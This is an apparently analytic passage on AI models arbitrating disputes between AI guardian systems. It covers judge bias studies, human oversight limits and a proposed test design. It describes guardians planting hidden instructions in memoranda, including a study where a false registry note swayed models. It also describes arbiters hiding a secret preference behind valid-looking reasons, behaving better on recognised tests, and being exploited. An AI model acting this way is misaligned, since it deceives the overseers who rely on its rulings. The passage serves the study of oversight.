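Suttle and Lillis tested whether weak advocates lose because they miss good points or because they present them badly. They repeated the experiment after showing the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. For judges built on large models, the average advantage changed by less than three percentage points, so presentation probably mattered a good deal.

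Judges should be open to some persuasion, since hearings would otherwise have no purpose. But these appeals had no agreed right answers, so the experiment cannot show how often the better advocate persuaded a judge to rule wrongly. A judge that resists persuasion may also simply be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

A guardian could also cheat by planting instructions in the material the arbiter reads. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) added a false registry note to the facts of human-rights cases, instructing the model to find a violation. Five small open models returned that verdict in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. A stronger arbiter might ignore such a crude trick, but a guardian as capable as the arbiter could probably devise a subtler one.

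### An arbiter related to the guardians

If the company that trained the pathogen guardian also supplies the arbiter, the arbiter might favour that guardian, or the two might make the same mistakes.

There is strong evidence that recent models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. A model might rank its own answer first because it is good, so the researchers compared that ranking with the average from the other seven judges. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol.

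Removing the scoring criteria left the bias about the same, and revealing the names reduced it by less than a tenth. Concealing which guardian wrote a memorandum would therefore not make a related arbiter neutral. Longer answers also ranked higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling in length, so every guardian's memorandum should have the same word limit.

AI judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models and never let a model judge its own work. Judges still supported answers from their own family more than the other judges did, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The average was 6.7 points, more than three times the small bias assumed in the earlier calculation of how far a biased arbiter moves a boundary. Familiarity may explain much of this effect, because models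 found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the measured effect by 61 per cent. An arbiter might prefer the pathogen guardian's memorandum partly because it resembles what the arbiter would have written.

The judges in this study also changed their choice of winner 55.4 per cent of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. Random choices would have changed only half the time, so the judges must often have been following position rather than content. These were older models, but running every dispute in both orders, and sending it to people if the rulings differ, is an easy precaution.

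An arbiter based on an earlier version of the guardian's model might still favour the guardian. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that one model that judges both images and text tended to favour its own successors.

Even an arbiter unrelated to any guardian would have its own outlook. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had several models translate the same legal provisions into formal logic and looked for cases that the translations decided differently. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans police from using AI to sort people by race from biometric data, a point on which legal commentators also disagree. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, concludes that choosing a model is now an exercise of legal judgment. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, add that private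 interests shape these models. Whoever chooses the arbiter's model is much like a government appointing a judge and should face similar limits.

Shared mistakes are harder to detect than favouritism because they produce agreement. If the arbiter and the pathogen guardian learned biology from the same data, both might mistake a dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one. The arbiter would then find the guardian's memorandum convincing because it had made the same error.

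Using three arbiters from different companies would help if, as with backup guardians, their mistakes were independent. If each independently got 10 per cent of disputes wrong and every disagreement went to people, all three would agree on the wrong answer once in 1,000 disputes, and 27 per cent of disputes would be referred. The human board could then support a system that handles nearly 90 disputes a day. But if all three shared half their mistakes, they would be wrong together in 5 per cent of disputes, with no disagreement to alert people.

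Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion fit an arbiter better than they fit the guardians, because an arbiter only answers questions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay based on the same report, recommends using fixed models. An arbiter running on a fixed model would not favour a guardian in return for past help, but it would keep any bias it started with.

### AgentCity leaves the judging to people

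One recent design uses no AI judges. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy of AI agents that belong to different people. The design divides power three ways. The agents vote on the rules and record them as smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the work within those rules. People judge what goes wrong, and each agent has an identifiable human owner who bears the penalty.

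A monitor compares each agent's behaviour with its usual behaviour and freezes work that looks abnormal. The freeze needs no human approval, so suspect work stops even if the judges don't respond. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), the broader working paper behind the design, also puts adjudication before any irreversible action. Both ideas suit the laboratory's DNA order better than the run at the data centre, where a long freeze is itself dangerous.

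The human panel needs at least five members. Each puts down a deposit, and none may judge a case involving one of their own agents. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value of the work in dispute, which should make bribery pointless. Guardians could not copy this safeguard, because nobody can put down a deposit comparable to the cost of a pandemic.

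Ruan and Zhang published before they had their main results. They had run small pilots with five agents, and the full experiment was still in progress on a test blockchain. The experiment compares four arrangements, from no rules to the complete system, and runs each one ten times with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents join, five of them voting as a bloc, 20 of the best-rated agents disappear, and a finished piece of work fails its inspection.

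Even good results would be weak evidence about human judging, because a program with fixed rules stands in for the panel. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this makes the judges look more consistent than real ones would be. The panel can also amend the system's constitution and punish owners, so it resembles the human board more than a boundary court.

### When overseers cannot evaluate the authority

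Human arbiters help only if they can tell a good decision from a bad one. Rost argues that when they cannot, several safeguards fail together.

Three standards for judging an authority matter here. On one common view, an authority is legitimate only if the people under it can understand and assess its reasons. It is accountable if somebody can see what it does, demand an explanation and impose a penalty. People are free from domination if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with them, including power that its holder uses kindly.

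In human institutions, one safeguard can fail while the others hold. A central bank may reveal little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and later appoint another. Rost argues that when an authority is far more capable than its overseers, the safeguards fail together. People who cannot follow its reasoning cannot assess its explanations, so they don't know when to penalise it, and they may not recognise an abuse they ought to resist.

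Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might fail to follow an AI's reasoning. They may lack the tools to see it, or they may see every step and still not understand. Better tools could fix only the first problem. People could instead judge the AI by its results, but it might be able to influence the measures they use.

Rost's remedy includes having an independent party decide where an authority's field ends. If that party is an AI as capable as the guardians, the same problem arises with the arbiter, because people would be unable to evaluate it.

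### Whether short rulings escape the problem

A competence ruling can be much easier to check than to produce. Suppose the arbiter gives the run to the training guardian, quotes the clause about unlicensed models above a stated size, and records that the model has no licence and exceeds the limit. A lawyer and an engineer could confirm the ruling in ten minutes without knowing how the arbiter works. Checking 1,440 rulings a day would take 30 such pairs working eight-hour shifts, which is affordable for a system that guards against catastrophe.

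A short ruling is a problem when it rests on a fact that people cannot check. Whether the run counts as one of the pathogen guardian's "measures to contain an outbreak" may depend on whether its treatments are likely to work. The arbiter could answer in one sentence that summarises an analysis no virologist can follow.

An AI arbiter's stated reasons may also differ from those that produced its ruling. Posner calls this one of the main obstacles to AI judges, and *Cited but Not Consulted* offers some support. When the researchers changed the legal authority a model was supposed to apply, its verdict changed in 31 to 59 per cent of cases. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right under both authorities, but the models followed the false registry note far more often than they responded to the change in the law.

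In a clear case, a reviewer who finds the arbiter's reasons valid can sensibly ignore what actually produced the ruling. But an arbiter that secretly preferred to keep models running could give every unclear case to the pathogen guardian and still pass every review. Reviewers could detect this bias only by looking for a pattern across many rulings.

Designers could try making the arbiter less capable than the guardians, since Rost's argument depends on the gap between an authority and its overseers. People might well understand a modest model that only reads mandates. But that model would be in the same weak position as a human board when dealing with the guardians. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the better advocate's average advantage was about 10 to 13 percentage points when the leading companies' large models were judging, and as much as 20 when their small ones were.

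Rost's argument therefore applies to short rulings where the boundary between mandates depends on a forecast, but not where it depends on things people can check, such as a model's size or whether it has a licence. Drafters can replace some forecasts with facts that can be checked, for example by letting the pathogen guardian claim only work that a named health agency has certified as outbreak response. Disputes that still depend on a forecast are better left to people, with an interim rule that applies until they decide.

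### A test that would settle more

None of these experiments has an AI draw the boundary between two other AI systems that are both trying to win. A better test would start with written mandates and several thousand planted disputes that people had already resolved. The method of *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* could generate the difficult disputes. Several models would translate the mandates into formal logic, a program would search for cases where the translations give different results, and lawyers would decide those cases and write their decisions into the mandates.

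The central part could borrow the design of *Judge AI*, with the mandates in place of precedent and the stakes in place of sympathy. Half the disputes would favour the training guardian on the wording and half the pathogen guardian. Within each half, the testers would vary which result looked better for the public. If the arbiter's rulings followed the stakes, it would be deciding the merits, whatever its reasons said. Other changes would test other faults:

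| Change to the dispute | What a sound arbiter does |
|---|---|
| More hospital patients depend on the power line | Gives the same ruling |
| The guardian that should win would now issue the opposite order | Gives the same ruling |
| "Must not" becomes "is prohibited from" | Gives the same ruling |
| The memoranda arrive in the other order | Gives the same ruling |
| The model falls below the size in the training mandate | Changes its ruling |
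| Both guardians are within their mandates but their commands clash | Answers that there is no boundary dispute |

The testers would need to score answers for correctness as well as consistency. In a test on contracts, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that one model answered 24 of 30 questions consistently but got three of those wrong, and another answered 25 consistently but got four wrong.

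Testers should reward guardians for winning, to give the guardians a reason to exaggerate, omit evidence and hide instructions in their memoranda. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has a useful scale of pressure, from mild doubt through counterarguments and appeals to expert authority to a made-up consensus. At the top, another AI adapts its persuasion over ten turns. If the correct answers are known, testers could see whether a skilled advocate mostly corrects the arbiter's mistakes or causes them, which Suttle and Lillis could not. To measure favouritism, testers should have each company's arbiters rule on the same memoranda from every company's guardians.

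Auditors could also detect bias much sooner by using disputes with known answers. An auditor who only counts wins needs about 3,900 rulings to have a good chance of noticing that one guardian wins 52 per cent of them. Suppose an arbiter hears 1,000 planted disputes, of which each guardian should win half, and makes 20 mistakes that all favour the pathogen guardian. That guardian also wins 52 per cent, but there is only about a one-in-a-million chance that a fair arbiter's 20 mistakes would all favour it.

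To detect drift, the arbiter would decide a set of disputes that the guardians never see, once at the start and again after every 1,000 ordinary rulings. A changed answer would show that the arbiter had drifted. If its answers stayed the same while one guardian won more and more ordinary disputes that it should have lost, that guardian would probably have learned how to exploit the arbiter. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) reports a similar repeat test on complaint decisions. When GPT-4o-mini decided identical texts again at a later date, 97.2 per cent of its decisions matched, and the rest did not lean either way.

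The human reviewers need testing too. Testers could insert wrong rulings with plausible reasons among the arbiter's real ones and count how many the reviewers catch when they spend ten minutes on each. This would measure how serious Rost's worry is, at least for these rulings. If reviewers caught nearly all the errors about licences but few of those about outbreaks, designers would know to keep outbreak disputes away from the AI.

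Even a good result would leave some doubts. An arbiter might recognise the planted disputes and behave better in them than in real ones. Because the planted disputes have known answers, the test would also leave out disputes whose answers nobody knows, and those may matter most. The result would hold only for the guardians that took part, so the test would have to be run again after an upgrade to any of them.
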